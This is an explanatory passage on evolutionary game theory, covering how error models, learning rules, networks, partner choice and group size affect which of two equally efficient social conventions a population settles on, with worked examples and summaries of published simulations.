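One can measure how hard a convention is to leave by adding up the weights of the errors needed to reach the edge of its basin. Under uniform errors, each error has a weight of 1. Under logit choice, the weight is the payoff lost, and under probit choice it is half the square of that loss. An agent who errs loses 1 at all-X and 2 at all-Y, and the loss shrinks to 0 as the population approaches the threshold. This gives the following totals per member of the population.

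| Errors | Leaving all-X | Leaving all-Y | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Logit | 1/6 | 2/3 | 4 |
| Probit | 1/18 | 4/9 | 8 |

All three rules favour Y, and the payoff-dependent ones favour it more strongly. Staudigl cites a more general result by the economist William Sandholm that every noisy best-reply rule of this type selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in symmetric two-by-two games. When the threshold is one half, none of these rules selects either convention.

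The advantage of Y depends on people moving one at a time. In *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium*, Avrachenkov and Singh (2015) let randomly formed groups change their actions together whenever every member gains. The groups also occasionally make a joint mistake. Avrachenkov and Singh prove that an equilibrium is stochastically stable if no group could move in a way that benefits all its members. Both all-X and all-Y qualify, because nobody can earn more than 2. One joint mistake by the whole population is enough to leave either, so the width of the basins no longer matters. The population could still spend more time in one convention than the other, but neither would disappear as mistakes became rarer.

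### Small leanings in large populations

A slight imbalance in the starting states can decide which convention wins, even when payoffs and learning are symmetric. Suppose each agent independently starts on A with probability 0.52 and on B otherwise, and the convention with the initial majority wins.

| Number of agents | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 66% |
| 1,000 | About 90% |
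| 10,000 | Over 99.99% |

If each of *N* agents chooses A with probability 0.52, A leads by 0.04*N* on average, while chance typically moves the lead by about √*N*. The ratio of the average lead to this chance variation is 0.04√*N*, which is 0.4 for 100 agents and 4 for 10,000. In a population of a million, a probability of 0.5002 would be enough to give A the same 66 per cent chance that 0.52 gives it among 100 agents. An experimenter could not detect so small a leaning by questioning a few hundred people. This is the simplest way for a collective bias to arise, since nearly every large population adopts A although its members are almost indifferent.

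The calculation assumes that the majority wins. Suppose instead that at each step a randomly chosen agent copies the action of another. A step is as likely to add an A player as to remove one, so the expected share of A players stays at 0.52. The share eventually reaches 0 or 1, so A wins with probability 0.52, whatever the population size. Amplification therefore requires a learning rule that favours the more common action, as best-reply learning does in a coordination game.

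It also requires that agents lean the same way in every history. A passing fashion might make each agent start on A with probability 0.52 in half of all histories, and on B with probability 0.52 in the other half. A large population would then almost always settle on the fashionable convention, but A and B would be equally likely overall. The starting states would still satisfy the symmetry condition, which applies to their distribution across histories, not to each history separately.

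### How the learning rule matters

The way a learning rule resolves ties can be enough to break the symmetry. Suppose that in each period every driver observes two others chosen at random, copies them if they agree, and keeps left if they don't. If a share *p* keeps left, the share in the next period is 1 − (1 − *p*)², because a driver keeps right only after seeing two others do so. This is larger than *p* whenever both conventions are in use. If 10 per cent start on the left, the share rises to 19, 34, 57, 81 and 97 per cent over the next five periods. The basin for keeping left therefore covers nearly all starting states, although the payoffs are symmetric. If drivers observed three others and copied the majority, there would be no ties and each basin would again cover half of the starting states.

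Label-neutral rules, which treat the options alike whatever they are called, can also lead to different outcomes from the same starting point when the payoffs are not symmetric. In symmetric games with two actions, best-reply learning and replicator dynamics always have the same basins of attraction, because the action with the higher payoff spreads under both rules. But Golman and Page (2009) show in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules* that adding one action can make the basins almost completely different.

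In their games, the two equilibria have payoffs of 1 and 2, so they are not equally efficient. Adding 1 to every payoff that players earn against the first action gives both equilibria a payoff of 2. This also raises the payoffs of all three actions by the same amount in any given state of the population, so the paths under both learning rules stay the same. Here is one of the adjusted games.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
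|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | −10 | −0.1 |
| **B** | −997 | 2 | 2 |
| **C** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All-A and all-B are equilibria, but all-C is not, because B does better against C than C does. Suppose a third of the population starts on each action. The average payoffs are then −2.7 for A, −331 for B and about 0.3 for C.

Under best-reply learning, agents switch to C, which has the highest payoff. They leave A and B at the same rate, so A players keep meeting enough B players to make A worse than C. Once only about 2 in 1,000 agents play A, the huge loss from playing B against A hardly affects B's average payoff. B then becomes the best reply, and the whole population ends up playing B.

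Under replicator dynamics, C does better than A, but both spread because B does so badly that the average payoff in the population is about −111. B dies out, and with no B players left to lower A's payoff, A overtakes C and the population ends up at all-A.

The two rules lead to different conventions whenever A and B each start with more than a tenth of the population, which is true of 64 per cent of possible starting mixtures. Golman and Page make the losses more extreme by raising a parameter *N*, which is 10 in this example. When *N* is 100, the rules lead to different conventions from at least 96 per cent of starting mixtures, and the figure approaches 100 per cent as *N* grows. Either of two equally efficient conventions can therefore be almost certain to emerge, depending on how people learn.

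A population that mixes two learning rules can settle on an equilibrium that neither rule usually reaches alone. Golman (2010), in *Why Learning Doesn’t Add Up*, constructs a game with five actions in which replicator dynamics almost always lead to one equilibrium and imitating the most successful action almost always leads to another. If agents sometimes use one rule and sometimes the other, the population almost always reaches a third. When the payoffs are extreme enough, even a tiny probability of imitating the most successful action leads to this third equilibrium. The three equilibria have different payoffs, but adding constants to the payoffs would again equalise them without affecting the learning.

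These games are contrived, and Golman and Page admit that those in their first class are unlikely to arise in the real world. The examples depend on a tempting action that eventually disappears. They are a good reason to distrust predictions from a single learning rule in games with many actions, but they don't apply to driving, where best-reply learning and replicator dynamics make the same prediction.

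The condition on matching fails when agents choose whom to meet, as in Foley and colleagues' hawk-dove simulations.

### Which errors are plausible

Errors are part of the learning rule, so equal odds also require error rates to stay the same when the conventions are swapped. Bergin and Lipman's theorem about state-dependent errors also applies to equally efficient conventions. When the basins are equally wide, even halving the error rate in one of them has a large effect on the odds.

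Suppose drivers err with probability ε when most people keep right and with probability ε/2 when most keep left. Leaving either convention takes errors by about half of the *N* drivers, so leaving the right is roughly 2^(*N*/2) times as likely as leaving the left, or about 10¹⁵ times for 100 drivers. Both conventions are still stochastically stable, because this ratio stays the same as ε shrinks and neither convention's share of time falls to zero. But for practical purposes the population always keeps left. Two conventions that take equally many errors to leave can therefore have very different odds, and stochastic stability doesn't show whether they do.

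The odds could become unequal if drivers had a reason to err less often on one side of the road. If their care depends only on how much they would lose from a mistake, as in van Damme and Weibull's *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities* (2002), they err equally often on both sides and the odds stay equal.

In *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions*, Ille adds that people with more to lose may also look at more of what others have done before choosing. A larger sample has much the same effect as a lower error rate, because more people must err before the sample misleads anyone. Ille finds that when the payoff table is symmetric between the players, the standard prediction still holds if people with more to lose make fewer errors or take larger samples.

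But Ille also points out that when the population is split about equally between evenly matched conventions, both actions earn about the same, so people have little reason to avoid errors and may choose almost at random. If the basins are roughly equal in size, the population can then fluctuate around an even mixture and never establish either convention, even though the two have equal odds. This requires error rates to stay high near an even split, whereas the usual models let them fall towards zero everywhere.

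Errors could also depend on experience. According to Bergin and Lipman, the economist Lawrence Blume studied a model in which people experiment less in a state the more often the population has been there. A convention established early then becomes harder and harder to leave, and several long-run outcomes are possible. Such a rule can be label-neutral, giving the two conventions equal odds at the outset, but early accidents still affect which convention prevails even in the ultralong run.

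### When each side prefers a different convention

The form of the errors matters most when the conventions favour different people. Suppose one group prefers Luigi's, another prefers Fabio's, and every meeting is between a member of each. As with the two friends, each person gets 2 for meeting at their favourite restaurant, 1 for meeting at the other and nothing if they fail to meet.

If everyone goes to Luigi's, there are two ways for the population to leave:

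- A share *q* of the first group goes to Fabio's by mistake. A member of the second group then earns 2*q* at Fabio's and 1 − *q* at Luigi's, so Fabio's is the best reply once *q* exceeds 1/3.
- A share *q* of the second group goes to Fabio's. A member of the first group then earns *q* at Fabio's and 2(1 − *q*) at Luigi's, so *q* must exceed 2/3.

When the groups are similar in size, the easier way out of Luigi's thus relies on errors by the people who like Luigi's best. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), in *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, consider this an implausible account of social change. Under uniform errors, a new contract comes about through the mistakes of the people who lose by it. In real conflicts over crop shares or the recognition of trade unions, people who refuse the existing terms usually hope for better ones. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles therefore assume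 that people deviate from a convention intentionally, and only towards one they would prefer.

When the two groups are the same size and learn in the same way, the symmetry argument applies and none of this affects the odds. The form of the errors becomes decisive when the groups differ. Suppose 60 people prefer Luigi's and 40 prefer Fabio's.

| Errors | Leaving Luigi's | Leaving Fabio's | Group favoured |
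|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | About 20 of the 60 must err | About 13 of the 40 must err | The larger |
| Logit | Errors must cost about 27 in total | Errors must cost about 27 in total | Neither |
| Uniform and intentional | About 27 of the 40 must deviate | About 40 of the 60 must deviate | The smaller |

Intentional deviations favour the smaller group because a small group is more likely to reach a given share by chance, just as 7 heads in 10 tosses are more likely than 70 in 100. Uniform errors favour the larger group because each group's errors destroy the convention it prefers, and the smaller group is more likely to make enough of them. Under logit choice, people at their favourite restaurant lose twice as much by leaving as people at their less preferred one, but only half as large a share of them has to leave. These effects cancel exactly, so the conventions are tied even though the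 groups differ in size and the symmetry conditions fail.

The type of error matters less when an even split is also available. Suppose that two equally large groups divide 4 units and can settle on 1 and 3, 2 and 2, or 3 and 1. All three conventions are equally efficient, but no relabelling turns the even split into an uneven one, so only the two uneven splits must have equal odds. Under uniform errors, leaving the even split takes errors by 2/5 of a group, while leaving an uneven one takes errors by only 1/4, because those who receive 1 will switch for a smaller chance of 3. Under intentional deviations, the shares are 2/3 for the even split and 3/5 for an uneven one. The even split is stochastically stable in both cases.

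When the total varies between conventions, different kinds of error can lead to different norms. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, by Hwang, Lim and colleagues, combines uniform or logit errors with intentional or unintentional ones, and each of the four combinations selects a different way of dividing the gains. Errors that are both logit and intentional select the most equal division. The people with the lowest payoff have the least to lose by deviating, so the convention that makes the poorest group as well off as possible is the hardest to leave.

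An experiment at a Hong Kong university examined which errors people make when choosing contracts. In each of five sessions, two groups of ten chose among five contracts for 200 periods. Participants knew their own payoffs and saw how many members of the other group had chosen each contract, but they didn't know the other group's payoffs. More than 90 per cent of choices were best replies. Of the 1,012 that weren't, 844 were demands for at least as much as the best reply would give, which fits intentional deviation. People deviated in about 11 per cent of their choices when the best reply paid them little, compared with 2 or 3 per cent when it paid them well.

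This is fairly good evidence against uniform errors, though some of the 844 would have occurred by chance, since a person choosing at random will often ask for more. The sessions were also far too short to test the long-run prediction. Three settled on the same contract, the other two each settled on a different one, and only one of the five reached the most equal division. In three pilot sessions where participants could see everyone's payoffs, every group agreed on that division within a few periods, perhaps because participants already held a norm of equality.

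If errors are both intentional and payoff-dependent, the smaller group in the restaurant example keeps its advantage. People deviate from the convention that is worse for them and lose 1 by doing so. About 27 members of the smaller group would have to deviate to overturn the convention that is worse for that group, compared with about 40 for the larger group. *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2024) uses differences in group size and intentional deviations to explain how inequality between classes, ethnic groups, and men and women can persist without formal institutions, even when it is inefficient. In the 2017 draft, the explanation requires that deviations be intentional enough and that the subordinate class be large enough relative to the elite.

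## Simulations on fixed and changing networks

In most of the models so far, any two agents are equally likely to meet. People deal mainly with neighbours, relatives and colleagues. Modellers represent this with a network, in which each agent is a node and a link joins two agents who interact. A fixed network affects how a population reaches a convention, but it gives neither of two interchangeable conventions an advantage. When agents learn whom to meet, one convention can become much more likely than another that is just as efficient.

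### What a fixed network can change

Suppose drivers on a fixed network meet only the people they are linked to, and learn by a label-neutral rule. Swapping left and right at every node turns each state of the population into its mirror image without moving any driver or changing any link. Any two drivers are therefore as likely to meet in a state as in its mirror image, so the matching condition in the symmetry argument holds. If the payoffs and starting states are also symmetric, left and right are equally likely to prevail, however irregular the network is.

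A network can still make some people's starting behaviour matter much more than others'. Consider a star, in which a hub is linked to ten other agents who are not linked to each other. At each step, a randomly chosen agent copies a randomly chosen neighbour. If the hub starts by keeping left and the other ten start by keeping right, the probability that everyone eventually keeps left is 1/2, compared with 1/11 if any agent could copy any other.

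Counting each left-driver once for every link it has shows why. The hub has ten links and the others have one each, so the count starts at 10 and must end at either 0 or 20. Where a link joins two agents who disagree, either may copy the other. An agent with *k* links copies across that link with a probability proportional to 1/*k*, but its switch changes the count by *k*. The two possible switches therefore cancel out on average and the expected count stays at 10, so left must prevail half the time. If the hub is equally likely to start on either side, left and right still have equal odds. But a slight bias in the hub's starting side affects those odds as much as the same bias in all ten of the others.

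A similar weighting appears under more complicated learning rules. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games* (Guo, 2023) models agents whose attraction to each action rises with the payoffs that action brings and fades over time. If all agents start close to indifferent, a weighted average of their initial attractions determines which action the population ends up favouring. The weights depend on agents' positions in the network and on how they learn. Under some conditions, agents have more influence if they reliably choose the action that attracts them more, and less if they forget quickly. The average predicts the outcome less well when initial attractions vary more, but in Guo's numerical calculations it remained fairly accurate even when agents started some way from indifference.

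Networks also affect speed. Suppose the drivers live around a lake, and each meets only the neighbour on either side. Each driver copies the two neighbours if they agree and tosses a coin if they disagree. Blocks of left-drivers and right-drivers soon form, and after that only the drivers at the borders change. The borders drift at random until two meet and a block disappears. A border takes about *d*² moves to drift *d* places, so drifting 500 places takes about 250,000 moves. The same number of drivers would agree much sooner if anyone could meet anyone, because the majority convention would spread faster as its lead grew.

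The lake also removes the advantage of a small initial majority. A driver who follows two neighbours when they agree and tosses a coin when they disagree has the same chance of choosing each side as one who copies a neighbour at random, and random copying doesn't amplify a small majority. Since everyone has two links, all drivers have equal influence, and a starting probability of 0.52 gives left only a 52 per cent chance of prevailing.

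If drivers whose neighbours disagree stay as they are instead of tossing a coin, the borders stop moving and the two conventions coexist permanently. A patchwork of conventions is stable in the driving game if at least half of each driver's neighbours keep to the same side as that driver. Game theorists call such groups cohesive. Two villages of ten people meet this condition if everyone meets everyone else in their own village and a single pair of friends connects the two, because even the friends have nine neighbours on their own side and one on the other. Each village is equally likely to settle on the left or the right, so if the friends have little influence while this happens, the villages will end up with different conventions about half the time. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) studies agreement and fragmentation among language models on networks.

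The guarantee of equal odds on any fixed network applies to conventions that differ only in their labels. For the ownership and host-guest conventions, swapping the labels means exchanging hosts and visitors. This leaves the process unchanged if, for example, a coin toss decides who visits whom each time two neighbours meet. But if every agent in a star network makes one visit per round, the hub mostly learns how to host and the others mostly learn how to visit, so exchanging the roles would change the process.

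### Fixed networks and unequal risk

Most research on local interaction is about conventions that differ in payoff or risk, as in the games Weidenholzer (2010) surveys in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*. A fixed network can affect how likely each convention is to prevail in these games because the conventions are not interchangeable.

In the earlier game, everyone earns 2 under either convention, but an agent who fails to match gets 1 from Y and nothing from X. On a ring, an agent with one neighbour playing each action earns 2 in total from X and 3 from Y, and so chooses Y. Two adjacent Y players therefore keep playing Y, and the X players on both sides of them switch one after another until everyone plays Y.

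The wait for the safer convention is much shorter when agents interact only with their neighbours. Suppose 100 agents on a ring are playing X, and each errs on average once in 1,000 periods. Two neighbours erring together are enough to start the change, and this happens somewhere on the ring about once in 10,000 periods. Binmore and Samuelson give an example with the same number of agents, the same error rate and a similar threshold, but in which anyone can meet anyone. The expected wait there was about 10⁷² periods.

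Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, examined how fast such processes converge. In a large population with uniform matching, historical factors largely determine what people play. Ellison found that when people interact with only a few neighbours, the pressure towards the risk-dominant convention may decide the outcome instead. With local interaction, a population can therefore reach the ultralong run within a realistic time. Local interaction does not favour driving on the left or the right, since neither is riskier.

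On a star network, the less risky convention can lose its advantage. The hub is everyone else's only partner, so a single error by the hub can move the whole population from either convention to the other. According to Guo, Matthew Jackson and Alison Watts noted that either convention can then be stochastically stable. This result depends on all errors being equally likely. A hub with ten partners loses 20 by erring when everyone plays Y, but only 10 when everyone plays X. If errors that lose more are rarer, as under logit choice, the risk-dominant convention is stochastically stable on any fixed network.

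Learning also affects whether a population on a network reaches a single convention. In Guo's model, agents who choose inaccurately or forget quickly always end up favouring the risk-dominant action, even if they all begin by favouring the other. More accurate agents with longer memories can settle into many different patterns. Dall'Asta (2021), in *Coordination problems on networks revisited*, studied games where everyone does best if all choose the same action, but people differ in how many neighbours must choose it before they will. Full coordination was stochastically stable under a wide range of conditions. But best-reply learners and reinforcement learners with strong memories could get stuck in partly coordinated equilibria, whose number grows exponentially with the population.

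### Agents who learn whom to visit

On a fixed network, people who dislike how their neighbours behave can only change their own behaviour. In Foley and colleagues' 2018 simulations of the hawk-dove game, agents can also change whom they visit. Each agent has a weight for every other agent it could visit, as well as separate weights for playing hawk or dove as a host and as a visitor.

In every round, each agent visits one other agent. It therefore plays once as a visitor, but it may host nobody or as many as *N* − 1 visitors in a population of *N*. Hosts and visitors choose their actions independently. Whether an agent is choosing an action or a host, it picks option *s* with probability

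Pr(*s*) = (1 − ε) × *w*ₛ/*W* + ε/*n*,

where *w*ₛ is the weight on that option, *W* is the total weight on all the available options, *n* is the number of options, and ε is the error rate. After a meeting, the Roth-Erev rule changes each relevant weight from *w*ₛ to (1 − δ) × *w*ₛ + π*ₛ*, where δ is the discount rate and π*ₛ* is the payoff if the agent chose *s* and zero otherwise. In most of the reported simulations with errors, both rates are 0.01. At this discount rate, a payoff loses half its influence after about 69 further updates.

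All action weights start at 1. Each partner weight starts at 19/(*N* − 1), so an agent's partner weights initially add up to 19 whatever the population size. In a population of 20, each partner weight starts at 1, and if an agent earns 1 on its first visit, the probability that it will visit the same host next time rises from about 5 per cent to 10 per cent.

Visitors update their actions and their partner weights, while hosts update only their actions. Foley and colleagues reason that people can control how they behave and whom they visit, but not who visits them. They ran simulations with 20 to 2,000 agents for a million rounds and found four kinds of outcome.

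| Outcome | Behaviour at home | Behaviour away | Pattern of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Everyone plays hawk | Everyone plays dove | Spread roughly evenly |
| Host-guest | Everyone plays dove | Everyone plays hawk | Spread roughly evenly |
| Network | The hub plays dove, the others hawk | The hub plays dove, the others hawk | Almost everyone visits the hub |
| Hybrid | A few hubs play dove, the others hawk | Everyone plays hawk | Hubs visit each other, and the others visit hubs |

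No run ended at the mixed equilibrium, in which hawks often fight each other. Runs usually end in the network outcome when both host and visitor update their partner weights and agents don't distinguish between the two roles. When agents do distinguish the roles, runs with discounting and no errors typically end in hybrids. With errors, most populations reach one of the two conventions.

In the network outcome, the hub earns more than the other agents because it takes part in more meetings. With 20 agents and the payoffs from the earlier hawk-dove table, it gets only 0.2 from each meeting, but it receives 19 visits and makes one, so it earns 4 per round. The other agents earn 1 each, plus another 1 when the hub visits them.

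Foley and colleagues' control simulations kept the separate weights for hosting and visiting but made agents visit each other at random. When hosts and visitors had the same payoffs, these runs split evenly between the ownership and host-guest conventions. When visitors could learn whom to visit, the host-guest convention was by far the most common outcome in a search across nearly all possible symmetric payoffs. Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers, calls the ownership outcome "quite rare" in D'Amore-McKim School of Business' *The evolution of conflict resolution*.

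Host-guest outcomes remained common even when they were somewhat less efficient than ownership outcomes. For example, if a yielding host gets 0.4 from an aggressive visitor but a yielding visitor gets 0.5 from an aggressive host, each meeting is worth a total of 1.4 under the host-guest convention and 1.5 under the ownership convention. With random visiting, the ownership convention became more common in proportion to the size of such a difference. With partner learning, it became the more common outcome only when the payoffs favoured it very strongly. The host-guest convention was even more common when agents started with random action weights instead of equal ones.

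### Why choosing a host favours the visitor

Visitors do better with hosts who yield. If a visitor plays hawk and dove equally often and the host yields with probability *q*, then under the earlier payoff table the visitor earns an average of *q* when playing hawk and 0.2 + 0.4*q* when playing dove. The visit is therefore worth 0.1 + 0.7*q* on average, which is 0.52 if the host yields 60 per cent of the time and 0.38 if the host yields 40 per cent of the time.

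An agent doesn't need to work this out, because each visit to a more yielding host adds more to the agent's weight on that host. Suppose half the hosts are more yielding, half are less so, and none of them change their behaviour. If the agent divides its visits evenly at first, 58% of the weight they add goes to the more yielding hosts. Once the original weights have faded, those hosts get about 58% of the visits and 65% of the weight that the visits add.

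Agents also learn to be aggressive away from home by visiting hosts who yield. Against a host who yields 60 per cent of the time, hawk earns 0.6 and dove earns 0.44. Against one who yields 40 per cent of the time, hawk earns 0.4 and dove earns 0.36, a much smaller difference. As visitors become more aggressive, hosts learn to yield, because they get 0.2 by yielding to a hawk and nothing by fighting. Yielding makes them more attractive to visit, so the process reinforces itself.

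Aggressive hosts get no such help. A hawk visitor earns 1 from a yielding host and nothing from an aggressive one. A dove visitor earns 0.6 from a yielding host and 0.2 from an aggressive one. Both therefore return more often to yielding hosts, and any host that starts to defend its home loses visitors to hosts that yield.

According to Foley and colleagues, a population with a few hubs begins to move toward one in which everyone follows the host-guest convention when yielding hubs visit each other. A hub that visits an aggressive host can earn at most 0.2. If it happens to visit another hub, it can earn 1 by playing hawk, so it learns to return there and play hawk, while still yielding at home.

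Errors then help the convention spread to everyone else. Agents who are aggressive at home have few visitors and so few chances to learn. But with an error rate of 0.01, each agent still receives about one random visit every 100 rounds, or 10,000 over a million rounds. By this stage most visitors are aggressive, so the remaining hosts learn to yield too. Visitors then have no reason to prefer the hubs, and visits become roughly evenly spread. Some populations find the host-guest convention directly, but most pass through a stage with hubs, and many remain stuck there if there are no errors.

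The model fails the symmetry argument's condition on matching because only visitors choose their partners. If hosts instead chose whom to invite and visitors could not refuse, the simulation would be the same except that the labels "host" and "visitor" would be swapped, so the ownership convention would predominate. The bias therefore favours whoever chooses the meeting, which in this model is the visitor.

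Even with random visiting, the roles of host and visitor are only approximately interchangeable. Everyone makes exactly one visit per round, but in a population of 20, an agent has no visitors in about 36 per cent of rounds and two or more in about 26 per cent. A host with three visitors in a round learns from all three visits but cannot change its behaviour between them. This could give one convention a slight advantage. Foley and colleagues found an even split in 1,000 runs for each set of payoffs, so any advantage is probably small, although a difference of one or two percentage points could easily go undetected in that many runs.

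### Learning speeds, errors and scarcity

The host-guest convention doesn't need a finely tuned learning speed to predominate. Its advantage must shrink if partner learning becomes slow enough, since the two conventions are equally common without any partner learning. Foley and colleagues found fewer host-guest outcomes when partner learning was slower, but changing the relative speeds had little effect overall. Fast partner learning tends to produce network or hybrid outcomes when there are no errors, but with errors those outcomes disappear and most populations reach the host-guest convention.

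The results also look similar for populations of 20 and 2,000, and for error rates of 0.001 and 0.01. The simulations only show which convention a population reaches within a million rounds, starting from nearly random behaviour. The share of time it spends under each convention in the ultralong run could differ.

The payoffs are a more serious limitation. In this form of reinforcement learning, payoffs cannot be negative, so every visitor leaves the host at least as well off as before. A host who always yields can therefore do very well by attracting many visitors. That may be realistic for someone who offers guests the last helping of food, but much less so for a bird that would lose its only nest.

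Foley and colleagues assume that hosts who yield either keep their territory or can find another without a severe loss. They acknowledge that scarce territories, or losses large enough to threaten survival, could produce different results. Foley's coauthors Rory Smead and Patrick Forber pursue this point in *Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2022), arguing that ownership rarely evolves when the stakes are low and is no longer a mere convention when they are high.

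### Dominant individuals

In the 2018 model, all agents are also equally good at fighting. *Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) instead gives each agent a rank. When two hawks meet, the higher-ranked one gets *f* and the other gets nothing. Foley and colleagues varied *f* from 0, where rank makes no difference, to 1, where the higher-ranked hawk wins the whole prize and loses nothing by fighting. The main simulations had 20 agents. A dove earned 0.4 against a hawk and 0.6 against another dove, and a hawk earned 1 against a dove.

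When agents meet at random, an agent who outranks a share *R* of the others earns *Rf* on average by fighting hawks and 0.4 by yielding to them. If *Rf* is above 0.4, playing hawk is better whatever the opponent does. The top-ranked agent outranks everyone, so it has no reason to follow either convention once *f* exceeds 0.4. When *f* is 0.5, *R* must be above 0.8, and the top four agents meet this condition.

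The simulations matched this calculation. When *f* was below 0.4, the whole population settled on a convention, with the ownership and host-guest conventions equally common. Above that value, the strongest agents became bullies who played hawk both at home and away. At about 0.7, the convention collapsed and the population split into a top half that always played hawk and a bottom half that always played dove.

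Partner choice prevented this collapse. *Avoiding the bullies* found that when visitors could avoid the strongest agents, most of the population kept a convention at every level of *f*. At most about 20 per cent became bullies, and they had few or no visitors. When *f* was below 0.4, the convention was usually host-guest, as in the 2018 simulations. Above 0.4, it was always host-guest.

Rank gives visitors another reason to be aggressive. Every agent except the weakest can visit someone weaker and play hawk. Hosts mostly receive visitors who outrank them, so they learn to yield. The ownership convention would require weaker agents to yield when visiting, but even the second-weakest can do better by visiting the weakest and playing hawk. The ownership convention is therefore no longer stable when agents can choose their partners and differ greatly in power.

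The results for *f* above 0.4 are therefore weak evidence of how populations choose between equally efficient conventions. If only one of the two patterns is self-enforcing, the host-guest pattern isn't a convention in the sense used here. Foley and colleagues make a similar point about definitions that require a viable alternative. The results for *f* below 0.4 are more relevant, because both conventions are available there, and populations usually settle on host-guest.

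The 2021 simulations also tested the effect of learning speed. When *f* was 0.2 and partner learning was slower than action learning, about 90 per cent of interactions still followed the host-guest pattern. When *f* was 0.7, about 98 per cent did, even with very slow partner learning.

In another version, ranks changed every 1,000 rounds according to accumulated payoffs. Once *f* reached 0.4, agents began to alternate between yielding and fighting as hosts. A yielding host attracted many visitors, grew rich and rose in rank. It then began to fight its visitors, who learned to stay away. With fewer visitors, it earned less, fell in rank and eventually returned to yielding. Agents remained aggressive on nearly all their visits throughout the cycle, and the host-guest pattern persisted in the population even though individual hosts kept abandoning it.

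These cycles depend on hosts growing rich by yielding. Foley and colleagues tested this by subtracting a fixed cost for each interaction when they calculated ranks. The cycles disappeared, but the host-guest pattern still emerged, although some top-ranked hosts alternated between yielding and fighting. This only partly answers the concern about non-negative payoffs, because the cost affected ranks but not what the agents learned from each interaction.

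The same four researchers wrote the 2021 study and adapted their earlier model, including its learning rule, so the study doesn't independently confirm the bias. No model published between 2024 and 2026 appears to have confirmed or reversed it. One useful test would be to let hosts turn visitors away, since the bias depends on visitors having more control over who meets whom. Another would be to replace reinforcement learning with imitation. In a network with a hub, agents who copied the highest earner would copy the hub and so learn to yield both at home and away.

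## Simulations with groups of unequal size

Under the ownership convention, the host gets more than the visitor, but everyone hosts some of the time. Other conventions favour the same people in every meeting. Suppose two groups, the Blues and the Greens, divide something between them. "Blues get more" and "Greens get more" have the same total payoff, so they are equally efficient. The symmetry argument implies they are also equally likely if swapping the two groups changes nothing else. But if there are four times as many Blues as Greens, a Green meets Blues much more often than a Blue meets Greens, so swapping the groups would change who meets whom. In simulations, this difference alone can make one convention several times as likely as the other.

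### The Nash demand game

Most of these simulations use a simplified form of the Nash demand game. Two players divide a resource worth 10, and each demands a share without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Players can make a low, medium or high demand. The medium demand is always 5, and the low and high demands add up to 10. With demands of 4, 5 and 6, the payoffs are as follows.

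| | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| **5** | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **6** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Two groups can settle on any pair of demands that adds up to 10. Blues can demand 6 and Greens 4, Blues can demand 4 and Greens 6, or both can demand 5. As in the earlier example with 4 units, only the two unequal conventions are interchangeable.

Agents can see which group a partner belongs to and may treat outsiders differently from members of their own group. Each group therefore develops its own practice among its members, usually an even split, alongside the convention between the groups.

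### Why slow learners can get more

The idea that learning speed affects who gets more comes from biology. According to the Red Queen hypothesis, species that evolve quickly have an advantage over slower ones. But in *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found that when two species benefit from each other, the slower one tends to gain the larger share. In *The Cultural Red King Effect*, O’Connor (2017) compares this to Schelling's advice for winning a game of chicken. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to.

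In *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, Bruner (2019) showed that group size can create the same difference in speed. If Greens are 20 per cent of the population and people meet at random, 80 per cent of a Green's meetings are with Blues, but only 20 per cent of a Blue's are with Greens. A Green's average payoff therefore depends four times as much on how it treats Blues as a Blue's does on how it treats Greens. Under replicator dynamics, where behaviour with a higher payoff spreads faster, Greens adapt to Blues about four times as fast as Blues adapt to Greens.

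The model gives both groups the same preferences and abilities and includes no prejudice, but Greens still lose out when the low demand suits them best at the start. They quickly learn to make it, and the Blues then discover that they can safely demand more. Bruner calls this the cultural Red King effect. When quick learning helps the minority instead, researchers call it a cultural Red Queen effect.

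### A limiting case

An extreme example shows which of the two effects to expect. Suppose 4 and 6 are the only possible demands, and Greens adapt so fast that they all settle on their best demand before any Blue changes.

If 40 per cent of Blues start by demanding 6, a Green who demands 6 gets it from the other 60 per cent and earns 3.6 on average. Demanding 4 always earns 4, so the Greens all demand 4. Blues then earn 6 by demanding 6, so they all learn to demand it. If only 20 per cent of Blues start by demanding 6, a Green who demands 6 earns 4.8 on average, so the Greens all demand 6 and the Blues learn to demand 4.

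More generally, let *L* be the low demand, *H* the high demand and *q* the share of the slow group that starts by demanding *H*. A member of the fast group earns *L* from the low demand and *H*(1 − *q*) from the high one. The high demand is better when

*q* < 1 − *L*/*H*.

If every starting share *q* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the fast group's prospects depend on the demands. With demands of 4 and 6, the threshold is 1/3, and the fast group ends up with the low share whenever *q* is above it, which happens two-thirds of the time. With demands of 2 and 8, the threshold is 3/4, and the fast group ends up with the high share three-quarters of the time. Risking the low share to get the high one is usually worthwhile when the shares are 2 and 8, but usually not when they are 4 and 6, because 4 is nearly as good as 6.

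The advantage switches from one group to the other when the threshold is one half, which happens when the high demand is twice the low one. Below that ratio there is a Red King effect, and above it a Red Queen effect.

If both groups learned at the same speed, the threshold would not affect the odds. The group that started with more high demanders would get the high share, and the two groups would be equally likely to start with more. As one group learns faster, its starting behaviour matters less, until the outcome depends only on how the slow group starts.

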